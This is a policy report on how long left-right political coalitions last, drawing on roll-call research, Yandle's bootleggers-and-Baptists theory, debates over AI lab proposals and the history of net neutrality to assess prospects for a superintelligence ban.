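# How long left-right coalitions against technologies and corporate power last, and what that suggests for a superintelligence ban

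## What a left-right coalition is and what it means for one to last

A left-right coalition is an alliance of people or groups from the left and right, often from the outer wings of each, who work together on one issue but oppose each other on most others. In the United States, such coalitions have opposed wars, trade agreements, bank rescues and government surveillance. One of the newest is about artificial intelligence. On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to President Donald Trump, appeared on the same stage in Washington to demand tighter limits on AI (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026). Both want limits on superintelligence, but they disagree about China and, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), about whether Congress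 or the president should act.

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Legal definitions vary from bill to bill. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define it to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks and any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Left-right alliances are less surprising than newspapers tend to suggest. Sam Husseini, an advocate of left-right cooperation, collected press reports of it in 2013 for CounterPunch's *The Perennially "Unusual" Yet Somehow Ubiquitous Left-Right Alliance*. Reporters had used the word "unusual" for coalitions against a trade agreement in 1995, police seizures of property in 1999, the bank bailout in 2008 and phone surveillance in 2013. Husseini picked the examples to make a point, and each report describes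 a moment when the two sides came together. The list is therefore decent evidence that these coalitions form often, but it doesn't show how long they last.

### What counts as a left-right coalition

Three other kinds of agreement superficially resemble a left-right coalition. One is a compromise between moderates, in which members near the center of each party agree on a halfway position that the outer wings usually dislike. In a left-right coalition, the most committed members come from those wings, and they have not moved closer to each other on any other issue.

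In a vote trade, each side gets something different, so the two don't need a shared demand. American farm bills work roughly this way. Food stamps bring in members of Congress from cities, crop subsidies bring in members from farm states, and neither group has to care for the other's program. A real left-right coalition also opposed the 2007 farm bill. According to a newspaper report in Husseini's collection, reformers from both sides shared a demand to change the subsidy system itself.

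Voters can also agree without anyone organizing them. A poll may find that most Democrats and most Republicans dislike a company or a technology, even though no group campaigns on the issue and no legislator expects political consequences for ignoring it. Sometimes voters only appear to agree. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) gives the example of a survey that asks people whether they are fine with the current enforcement of immigration laws. Conservatives answer no because they want more enforcement and liberals answer no because they want less, so the survey finds a large majority whose members want opposite changes.

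Most of the alliances that matter here are single-issue coalitions, whose members have agreed on one demand and nothing else. Nobody seems to have a good count of them. The closest is a tally of 678 important foreign policy votes in Congress between 1991 and 2014, which the Social Science Research Council published during Trump's first term. In 4 percent of the votes, at least nine tenths of one party opposed at least nine tenths of the other. In 56 percent, the parties voted together almost unanimously. The remaining 40 percent were "cross-partisan", meaning that at least a tenth of one party's members broke with the party's main position. The tally shows that Congress doesn't divide only along party lines, but the 40 percent isn't a rate of left-right coalitions, because it includes rebellions by moderates as well as by the parties' wings, and because Congress is generally less divided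 over foreign policy than over domestic matters.

### Both ends against the middle

Legislators from the left and right wings sometimes vote the same way while wanting opposite things. Political scientists call this "ends against the middle" voting, and it is easy to confuse with a coalition.

Suppose a legislature of 100 members votes on a bill to cut the weapons budget by a tenth. Each member has a position on a line from −10, the furthest left, to +10, the furthest right. Current spending is at +4 and the bill is at 0.

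| Group | Members | Position | Distance to the bill | Distance to current spending | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wing | 26 | −8 | 8 | 12 | No |
| Center-left | 24 | −2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Center-right | 24 | +1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Right wing | 26 | +8 | 8 | 4 | No |

If all members voted for the option closer to their own position, the bill would pass by 74 to 26. Instead, the left wing votes No because the cut is too small, the right wing votes No because it wants no cut, and the bill fails by 52 to 48. Spending stays at +4, which the left wing likes even less than the bill. The two wings cannot write a replacement together because the left wing would set spending at −8 and the right wing would set it at +8.

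Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describe the research on why the left wing does this as unsettled. Some scholars think these members want to show voters their ideological purity, and others think they are holding out for a better bill later. The behavior itself is well documented. Early in 2019, the House voted on a bill to avert a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall, while some liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut border detention enough. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery analyzed 846 roll calls from that Congress and estimated that nearly 17 percent split members in this or a similar way. For the Congresses from 2007 to early 2021, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

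The usual model for computing legislators' left-right scores from roll calls fits these votes badly. It sets the probability that a member votes Yes at Λ(β(x − α)), where x is the member's position on the left-right line, α is the position at which Yes and No are equally likely, β measures how sharply the vote divides left from right, and Λ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. This probability can only rise from left to right or, if β is negative, only fall, so it cannot match the table, where the Yes share is low at both ends and high in the middle. The model can fit the left wing's No votes only by flattening the curve, which gives the vote little effect on the scores, or by moving left-wing members toward the right.

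Which of these happens depends on how many members rebel. Voteview, the website that publishes the best-known scores, NOMINATE, illustrates this with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York. When many liberals join Republicans in voting against a bill, the vote counts for little in the calculation. When one liberal does so nearly alone, as Ocasio-Cortez did several times in 2019, the vote counts as strong evidence of conservatism.

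*Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) tries to correct for this by giving each member of the majority party a personal probability of voting No in protest whenever at least nine tenths of the party votes Yes. For the House of 2021 and 2022, the ordinary model ranked the six members of the "Squad", a group of progressive Democrats that includes Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. The corrected model ranked all six among the seven most liberal. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found the same distortion on the right. Its correction moved Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, from more conservative than about 76 percent of the House to more conservative than about 99 percent.

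Protest votes of the kind that Fowler and Lewis model make up about 1 to 3 percent of votes, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. This is consistent with the 17 percent figure, which counts whole roll calls on which the pattern appears and uses a looser definition. Identifying a left-right coalition requires looking at what each wing was asking for, because the scores alone would make the rebels look like moderates, and the vote totals alone would make the 2019 shutdown vote look like an alliance.

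### Five tests of survival

People who argue over whether a coalition "lasted" are often talking about different things. It helps to ask five questions separately.

1. Membership: do groups and leading figures from both wings still make the demand in public?
2. Voters: do supporters of both parties still agree with it, when pollsters ask about the demand itself and not about a general grievance?
3. Legislators: do members of both parties still vote for it, or at least sponsor it where no vote takes place?
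4. Passage: has it become law?
5. Enforcement: does the government carry the law out?

A coalition is durable, in this report, if both wings still support its demand after the demand becomes a subject of party conflict. Membership, voters and legislators bear on durability, while passage and enforcement measure success. A coalition can be durable or successful without being both. Party conflict is what usually breaks alliances, so if an alliance has held for two years while neither party's leaders took an interest, those years are only weak evidence of durability.

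A left-right coalition can break through polarization or partisan capture. Polarization happens when the two parties' supporters move to opposite sides of an issue, often after a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which side its supporters belong on. Partisan capture happens when one party adopts a cause and then either the other party's members leave it or the adopting party sets its terms. The two often occur together, but a party can take over a cause in Congress while ordinary voters on both sides still agree about it.

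To see how the tests apply, suppose a progressive privacy group and a conservative gun owners' group campaign together to stop carmakers from selling records of where people drive. 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support a ban. Congress passes one with votes from both parties, and the president signs it.

Two years later a new Republican president calls the ban a threat to American factories. The gun owners' group stops speaking about it. Nearly all House Republicans vote for repeal, and the bill passes the House but fails in the Senate with 54 votes. Support for the ban among Republican voters falls to 60 percent. The president has replaced the head of the agency that enforces the ban, the agency brings no cases, and carmakers start selling the records again.

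This coalition still passes the tests of voters and passage, but it fails on membership, legislators and enforcement. The ban is still in force on paper and polls still show broad agreement, yet the alliance is gone, and so is most of what it won. If the two groups instead never got a vote in Congress, but kept campaigning through the president's attack and still had sponsors from both parties ten years later, their coalition would have lasted without winning anything. Whether it would be better off than the first depends on whether a chance to pass the ban ever comes.

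### How Congress passes laws, blocks them and lets them expire

Much of a coalition's fate turns on procedure, and only a few rules matter for the cases that follow.

A bill needs a vote of the whole House or Senate, and the majority party's leaders can usually grant or withhold one. In June 2011, House Republican leaders canceled a vote on withdrawing American forces from the Libyan conflict amid signs that an alliance of liberals and conservatives might win it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that CounterPunch reprinted in part. House members can force a vote against their leaders' wishes if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign a petition. Majority-party members who sign defy their own leaders, so most petitions fall short.

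In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. One party seldom holds 60 seats, so most new laws need votes from both parties, which is why the invented repeal failed with 54 votes. Some measures need only a simple majority, including certain budget bills and resolutions that overturn a recent federal agency rule. In September 2003 the Senate used such a resolution to reject rules that would have let the largest media companies grow. Liberal and conservative organizations both backed the resolution, and it passed 55 to 40, with too few votes to have ended debate on an ordinary bill. A president can still veto what both chambers pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

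Blocking a new law is therefore much easier than enacting one. Supporters have to clear every one of these hurdles, while opponents need only one of the following: a House majority, 41 senators, a majority leader who will not schedule the vote, or a president whose veto is backed by more than a third of one chamber. Coalition partners also need to agree on less to block a bill. The two wings in the weapons example could defeat the bill without agreeing on any part of an alternative, but to enact one they would have had to agree on its text.

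A sunset date, when a law expires unless Congress renews it, gives this advantage to the law's critics. Defenders must assemble the votes to renew the law, and critics can block renewal by withholding theirs. A coalition that could never repeal a permanent law may therefore win changes to a temporary one each time it comes up for renewal.

A coalition with no hope in Congress may still win in a few state legislatures. But Congress can preempt state laws, which means replacing them with a federal law that bars states from setting stricter or different rules. One such law can undo years of state victories, and companies facing different rules in several states have a reason to ask for one.

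A nationwide ban on superintelligence would require a new law. Sanders and Bannon would need a bill that both wings of the coalition accept, floor votes in both chambers, very likely the support of 60 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

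## Moral campaigners and economic interests on the same side

A law can draw support both from people who believe in it and from people who stand to make money from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes alliances between the two. The title refers to US state laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because legal bars and liquor stores had to close for the day.

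Yandle developed the idea after taking a government job in 1976 reviewing proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators enough economics to stop them from imposing needless costs. To his surprise, many of them already knew the economics, and some companies worried that he might get rid of costly rules. He concluded that businesses and unions often want rules that shield them from competition and new technology, and that such rules can appear to serve only the public.

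Baptists make the moral case in public, while bootleggers put part of the profit they expect into politics, as Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The bootleggers' financial interest might not have won a Sunday ban by itself, according to Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. The two groups only have to lobby for the same law, without coordinating, and the Baptists may not even know who else is lobbying. A left-right coalition is different because its members knowingly act together and are divided by ideology. One campaign can be both, though. Independent repair shops, for example, profit from the right-to-repair laws that activists on the left and right support.

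### How a clean air law helped dirty coal

Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977. Coal from the western United States contains far less sulfur than eastern coal. A power plant can cut its sulfur pollution by buying western coal or by installing a scrubber, a costly device that cleans the exhaust. The law required scrubbers at all new coal-fired plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal, instead of setting a limit on pollution and letting each plant choose how to meet it.

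To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a plant pays $40 for a ton of eastern coal and $50 for a ton of western coal. A scrubber adds $25 per ton, and western coal meets the pollution limit without one.

| Rule | Cost with eastern coal | Cost with western coal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pollution | $65 | $50 | Western |
| Scrubber at every new plant | $65 | $75 | Eastern |

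With only the pollution limit, the plant buys cleaner western coal and skips the scrubber. If it has to pay for a scrubber anyway, western coal loses its advantage and the plant keeps buying from eastern mines. The plant's costs rise by $15 a ton, which its customers eventually pay. Eastern coal interests and most environmental groups celebrated the law. It may not have made the air much cleaner, since a utility could avoid the expense by keeping an old plant running instead of building a new one.

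Sometimes a limit on output alone can benefit companies that still have something to sell. In the early 1990s, court rulings and regulations that protected the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but it still had plenty of timber to sell, and lumber prices rose sharply. Its profit for the first quarter of 1992 was $86.6 million, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

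### Why the economic partner stays or leaves

Yandle claimed that lasting regulation arises when both moral campaigners and economic interests demand it. His claim is about laws, but the same reasoning suggests how long the alliance behind a law will last. A company has a reason to stay in the alliance as long as the rule adds more to its profits than lobbying costs. A president's attack on the rule doesn't change that calculation unless the company fears retaliation, so the company may keep supporting the rule even when politicians and voters follow their party in opposing it.

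A company's support for a rule depends on the market. Yandle listed several changes that can turn a company against a rule that once protected it, including new technology, population shifts and unexpected changes in the price of labor or materials. In one of his cases, regulation protected the telephone monopoly AT&T's wired network but kept the company out of newer fields. Once microwave links, satellites and computers had made those fields more promising, the protection was worth less to AT&T.

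The economic partner also tries to shape the law. Campaigners will usually accept several versions, and a company will push for the most profitable one. Bootleggers would back a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost their customers. Campaigners who care mostly about the principle may miss such differences in the details.

Companies and other interest groups may not ignore party conflict. In Grossmann's podcast interview *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson described groups that increasingly take positions outside their own fields to help unite one party's coalition. They do so under pressure, even though cross-party alliances have historically been better at changing policy.

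### Two objections

The theory may explain too much. Almost every rule raises somebody's costs and therefore helps a competitor, and almost every rule has a moral argument behind it, so someone who looks for a bootlegger and a Baptist after a law has passed will probably find both. In 1999 Yandle applied the theory to the Kyoto climate agreement, counted corn growers and even the European Union among the bootleggers, and wrote that the two groups "are everywhere". Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on Dudley's years in government, also calls the pattern universal, but finds that the winning moral arguments vary a great deal from one administration to the next. If that's right, the presence of both groups cannot explain why one proposal becomes law and another doesn't.

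Yandle's defenders can reply that the theory also makes testable predictions about what a rule will look like. Where an economic partner has shaped a law, we should find requirements to use a particular technology, stricter standards for newcomers than for existing companies, and exemptions for whatever already existed. A law with none of these features would count against the theory. We should also rarely find pollution taxes, because companies seldom lobby for higher taxes on themselves.

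The second objection is that a law can be good even if someone profits from it. Weyerhaeuser's gains are not evidence about whether the owls needed the forest, and organic food companies may gain from labels on genetically modified food whether or not shoppers deserve the information. I think the objection is correct, but it does not undermine Yandle's better examples. The scrubber rule was wasteful because another rule could have cut the same pollution for less money, and this would be true even if nobody had profited. If someone profits from a law, that is a reason to read its text carefully and compare it with the alternatives.

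### Whether unlike partners have more influence

Political scientists have tested the related idea that policymakers pay more attention to coalitions whose members have little in common. Early studies of lobbying coalitions found that joining one made no difference to success or was even associated with less success. Later studies looked at who the members were and found that diversity often helps.

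Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist, examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He recorded which organizations publicly supported or opposed each bill and whether a committee took it up, the stage at which most bills die. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* reports his finding that committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones, and campaign contributions made practically no difference. Diversity mattered more when the two parties shared control of the government. Lorenz argues that committee leaders, who have little time, treat diverse support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages.

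In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions got what they wanted more often than coalitions of similar groups on heavily lobbied issues, but less often on obscure ones. Junk argues that working with unlike partners is difficult, and worthwhile only when policymakers fear a backlash and want proof of broad support.

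Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) describes how advocates for poor Americans used such partners to make up for their lack of resources before the welfare reform of 1996. It covers only one episode, so it shows how the method can work but not how often it does.

None of these three studies measures whether a coalition gains influence by including both left and right. A business association and a charity are diverse in Junk's sense even if both lean left. The closest test is Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), a study of comments that groups jointly submitted on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not from bipartisan ones. Later research on rulemaking does find an advantage for partisan diversity, so the question is open. Some of the association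 may also run the other way, with many kinds of groups backing a bill because it already looks likely to advance. And because the studies measure influence, they provide little evidence about whether a coalition would survive a party fight.

### The charge of regulatory capture in AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, brought Yandle's theory into the AI debate in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and freely available models.

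The charge became more pressing when the executives asked for a slowdown. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading laboratory, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose halting training.

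On November 30 the laboratories went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies may use one model to build the next. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days and giving the government power to block training or releases, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

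David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but the makers of small custom models cannot. In September he had told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying they did not need an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said they did not need a government approval process in place of liability for harmful products.

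Some critics on the left also distrust the laboratories but want the opposite remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but he worries that evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fraction of their colleagues' pay will end up applying for jobs there, and that monitoring fails without a government to enforce it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Like the two wings in the weapons example, Sacks and Karpf could oppose the same bill but could not write one together. Populists who joined the fight over AI because they oppose corporate power would find it hard to accept any alliance with the laboratories.

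### Which AI rules would profit the leading laboratories

Sacks has a point that fixed costs favor large companies. A $20 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. Congress could remove most of this advantage by exempting small developers, and Amodei describes his outline as legislation for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. But the exemption could leave out small models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates.

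An antitrust exemption would be more valuable. Competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, which is why the law forbids most such agreements. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government help for legal reasons. A narrow exemption for safety limits might be justified, but this request comes closest to what a bootlegger would want.

The waiting period is harder to interpret. It would burden the most advanced companies the most, because they gain the most from using AI to build AI. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A cynic could answer that a legal wait would also slow Anthropic's rivals and help it stay ahead. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8 percent in early trading on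 the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), but one morning's price is weak evidence.

Amodei also rejected two protections that an incumbent would normally want. He wrote that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei took these positions. The positions make simple capture less likely but don't rule it out, since the proposals could change before Congress has a bill.

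A ban on superintelligence would affect the leading AI companies differently. They could keep selling their existing models, as Weyerhaeuser kept selling timber, and stop spending money on the race to build better ones. But their rivals could keep improving until they reached the legal limit, whereas Weyerhaeuser's competitors couldn't quickly grow new forests. The leaders would then have many competitors and no way to pull ahead. They would also lose whatever profits they expected from superintelligence. The broad definition in Sanders and Casar's bill might even cover some products already on sale.

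The leading laboratories have good financial reasons to oppose a ban, and Amodei does oppose one, calling a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The companies most likely to profit from a ban are those that have fallen behind or that sell less advanced AI. If these companies stay out of the campaign, supporters of a ban will have no economic partner to weaken its text, but also none to help pay for the lobbying.

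## How party leaders divide the supporters of a shared cause: net neutrality

Unlike a company, most voters can't calculate what a technical rule is worth to them, and they have little time to study it, so many look at where their party stands. When party leaders take sides, they can therefore split an alliance whose members still agree about the rule itself.

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular websites or charging some of them for faster delivery. In 2006 the Christian Coalition and the progressive group MoveOn campaigned for it together, but by 2018 only three Republican senators would vote for it. There is strong evidence that cues from party leaders influence their supporters' views, but this influence explains less of net neutrality's history than one might expect.

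### Why voters follow their party

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave committed liberal and conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In one version, the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, and no real American program was more generous. In the other, it paid $250, and no real program was harsher. Some reports added the parties' positions, for example that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans supported the plan. The students rated the plans from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

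| Students | What the report gave about the parties | Generous plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Nothing | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals | Democrats back the harsh plan, Republicans the generous one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives | Nothing | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives | Democrats back the harsh plan, Republicans the generous one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Both groups reversed their preference once they knew where the parties stood. Conservatives who saw the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details, so laziness doesn't seem to be the reason. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare followed their party's position as readily as those who knew little. Hardly anyone noticed the parties' influence on them. In a companion experiment, students rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that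 of typical Democrats' or Republicans' beliefs at 3.25.

Cohen's explanation is that supporters infer what a policy means from their party's position on it. A Republican who hears that Republicans support job training can think of it as helping people help themselves, while one who hears that they oppose it can think of it as a handout. This effect should be strongest when a policy's merits are ambiguous and its moral associations aren't yet settled, as with most rules about internet traffic. But the samples were small (54 liberals and 28 conservatives in the table), and few real cues are as clear as a 95 percent vote.

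Experiments also last only a few minutes. To study real campaigns, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. When an issue becomes prominent, voters' opinions about it often start to match their choice of candidate more closely. They may be choosing the candidate who agrees with them, or adopting the opinion of a candidate they had already chosen. Unlike a single poll, a panel can distinguish the two because it shows which came first. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalyzed four cases that other scholars had explained the first way, and argued for the second. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, reached the same conclusion with data from several countries.

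A New Zealand panel study followed voters through a debate over changing the national flag. About 30 percent of National Party voters and 28 percent of Labour voters moved toward their own leader's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. Some would presumably have changed their minds anyway.

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues (he later took both sides on banning TikTok too), which gave researchers an unusual chance to separate loyalty to a party from belief in its ideas. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) showed people real liberal or conservative statements by Trump. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

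### When voters resist

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues. Several weeks earlier, they had asked how much each person cared about each issue. They scored support for the liberal policy as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Hearing that Trump took the liberal side raised the average score by 0.32 among Republicans who didn't care about an issue at all, equivalent to 16 in every 100 switching from opposition to support. Among Republicans who cared very much, it raised the average by 0.22, equivalent to 11 in every 100 switching.

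A conservative cue had the opposite pattern. It moved the Republicans who cared most by 0.18 and those who cared least by only 0.06, which could be chance. This weakens the case for relying on passionate supporters to hold a left-right coalition together. If the pattern carries over, a conservative who feels strongly about the internet may resist a Republican president who asks for more regulation but follow one who attacks it.

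Other studies find that voters weigh cues against what they already know and value. In a Danish panel on a European referendum, Leeper and Slothuus (2016) found that voters adopted their party's position when it fitted their existing views of Europe or when they were ambivalent, and resisted it otherwise. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that clear information about a policy made people rely less on cues, whereas urging them to think harder had no measurable effect. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested 48 messages on 24 issues and found that cues from Trump or Joe Biden often moved their supporters more than the messages did, but people who received both still gave weight to the arguments.

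A coalition is therefore easiest to divide when supporters on one side agree with the demand only vaguely and learn what it involves just as they learn that their party opposes it.

### What a president's position does to Congress

Legislators know more than voters about most bills, but they have their own motive for following the party. A president's victories help the president's party at the next election and may hurt the opposition. Frances Lee (2008), in *Dividers, not uniters*, argues that this gives the opposition a reason to vote against a president's proposal even when it doesn't object to the content.

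Frances Lee studied some 8,600 Senate votes between 1981 and 2004. Nearly 4,000 of them concerned matters with no obvious liberal or conservative side, such as a mission to Mars. According to Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010), 39 percent of the votes on these matters divided along party lines when the president took no position, and 56 percent did when the president took one. The *New Yorker* passage in Longreads' *The Unpersuaded* (2012) gives a third instead of 39 percent.

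Presidents don't choose their issues at random, and some of these issues might have divided the Senate anyway. To account for this, Lee adjusted for the content of the votes. Baker (2016), in *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support*, instead compared members of opposite parties whose voting records were otherwise identical, on more than 6,000 votes from 1971 to 2010. On issues the president raised in the State of the Union address, members of the opposition were about 6 percent less likely to support the president's position. The gap grew with the time the president spent on an issue, but only when the other party controlled the House or Senate.

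These figures may understate or overstate what a president can do now, because the parties divide so often without prompting. In 2025 the Senate took 616 votes in which most Republicans opposed most Democrats, and Republicans won 577 of them, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The alliance of 2006

Net neutrality did not begin as a Democratic cause. In November 2002 Amazon, Microsoft, Disney and other companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, television and internet networks, to protect users' access to lawful websites. They took the phrase "net neutrality" from an essay by the law professor Tim Wu. The commission's Republican chairman, Michael Powell, responded with a speech in favor of four "freedoms" for internet users (Hart 2007, *Democracy in the Age of the Internet*).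 In March 2005 the FCC made a small North Carolina telephone company stop blocking a rival's internet calls.

But the same commission was also freeing broadband from the rules for telephone lines. In August 2005 it endorsed open access as a set of principles but did not make them binding. The threat to open access began to look real two months later, when Edward Whitacre, who ran the telephone company about to become the new AT&T, complained in an interview that Google and others wanted to use his "pipes" for free.

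The alliance grew in large part out of a friendship. Joan Blades, a founder of MoveOn, met Roberta Combs, the Christian Coalition's president, and her daughter Michele at retreats for leaders of opposing groups. Loeb recounts in *How the Christian Coalition and MoveOn Helped Save the Internet Together* that Blades and Michele Combs talked about children and divorce before they talked about telecommunications. Both organizations joined the SavetheInternet.com Coalition, which the media reform group Free Press announced in *Strange Bedfellows Unite to Save the Internet* (2006). Gun Owners of America and the American Civil Liberties Union were also members. Google, Amazon and eBay, which had money at stake, supported net neutrality rules too.

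Both groups feared being silenced. In a joint article for The Washington Times (2006), Roberta Combs and Blades warned that an internet provider that disliked either group's politics could legally slow or block its website. Michele Combs and Blades then delivered a petition with a million signatures alongside Senators Olympia Snowe, a Republican, and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat. Michele Combs thought that a campaign with only other conservative groups would have had far less effect.

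Other conservatives were organizing against them within weeks. In May 2006 Americans for Prosperity and the Institute for Liberty started a campaign against net neutrality, calling it a first step toward government control of the internet, according to *Conservatives band against Net neutrality* (2006). Christianity Today's *Net neutrality divides Christian conservative groups* reported that another dozen conservative and Christian groups began lobbying against it two years later.

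The alliance's one victory in Congress was blocking a telecommunications bill. In June 2006 the House rejected a net neutrality amendment to the bill by 269 to 152. A Senate committee then tied 11 to 11 on a similar amendment, with Snowe the only Republican in favor. The tie defeated the amendment, but the bill never reached a vote of the full Senate.

### Eighteen years of party-line votes

Barack Obama promised to protect net neutrality as a candidate in 2007, and after his election the FCC took up the cause. No more than three of the agency's five commissioners can belong to one party, and the president picks the chair. In December 2010 the three Democrats adopted binding rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, and the two Republicans dissented.

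A federal appeals court struck down most of those rules in January 2014. American law lets the FCC regulate "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, much like public utilities, but not "information services". The court found that the FCC had classified broadband as an information service while imposing duties allowed only for telecommunications services. On November 10, 2014, Obama publicly urged the commission to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, responded by likening net neutrality to Obama's health care law. The FCC did as Obama asked in February 2015, repealed the rules under Trump in December 2017 and restored them under Biden in April 2024.

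| Date | Vote | Democrats for net neutrality | Republicans for net neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | House, to require it by law | 141 of 199 | 11 of 222 |
| December 2010 | FCC, to adopt rules | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| November 2011 | Senate, to keep the rules | 52 of 52 | 0 of 46 |
| February 2015 | FCC, to adopt utility rules | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| December 2017 | FCC, to keep the rules | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
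| May 2018 | Senate, to restore the rules | 49 of 49 | 3 of 50 |
| April 2019 | House, to restore the rules | 231 of 231 | 1 of 191 |
| April 2024 | FCC, to restore the rules | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

(The Democratic column includes independents who sit with the Democrats, and only members who voted count.)

The 2018 vote was on a resolution that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. It passed 52 to 47 with the votes of three Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and John Kennedy of Louisiana. House leaders refused to schedule a vote, and a petition to force one fell short. Mike Coffman of Colorado was the only Republican who signed it. The next year a Democratic House passed its own bill, and the Republican Senate ignored it.

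Few Republicans in Congress supported net neutrality even before Obama took office, so the table doesn't fit well with the usual story that his support drove them away. About 5 percent of House Republicans voted for it in 2006, when George W. Bush was president, and 6 percent of Republican senators did in 2018. Support among Democrats changed far more, rising from 71 percent to 100 percent. This fits Frances Lee's finding, as Longreads describes it, that presidents persuade mainly their own party. Obama's influence was probably not the only cause of the Democrats' shift, since many moderate Democrats lost their seats in 2010 and millions of people wrote to the FCC in favor of strong rules in 2014.

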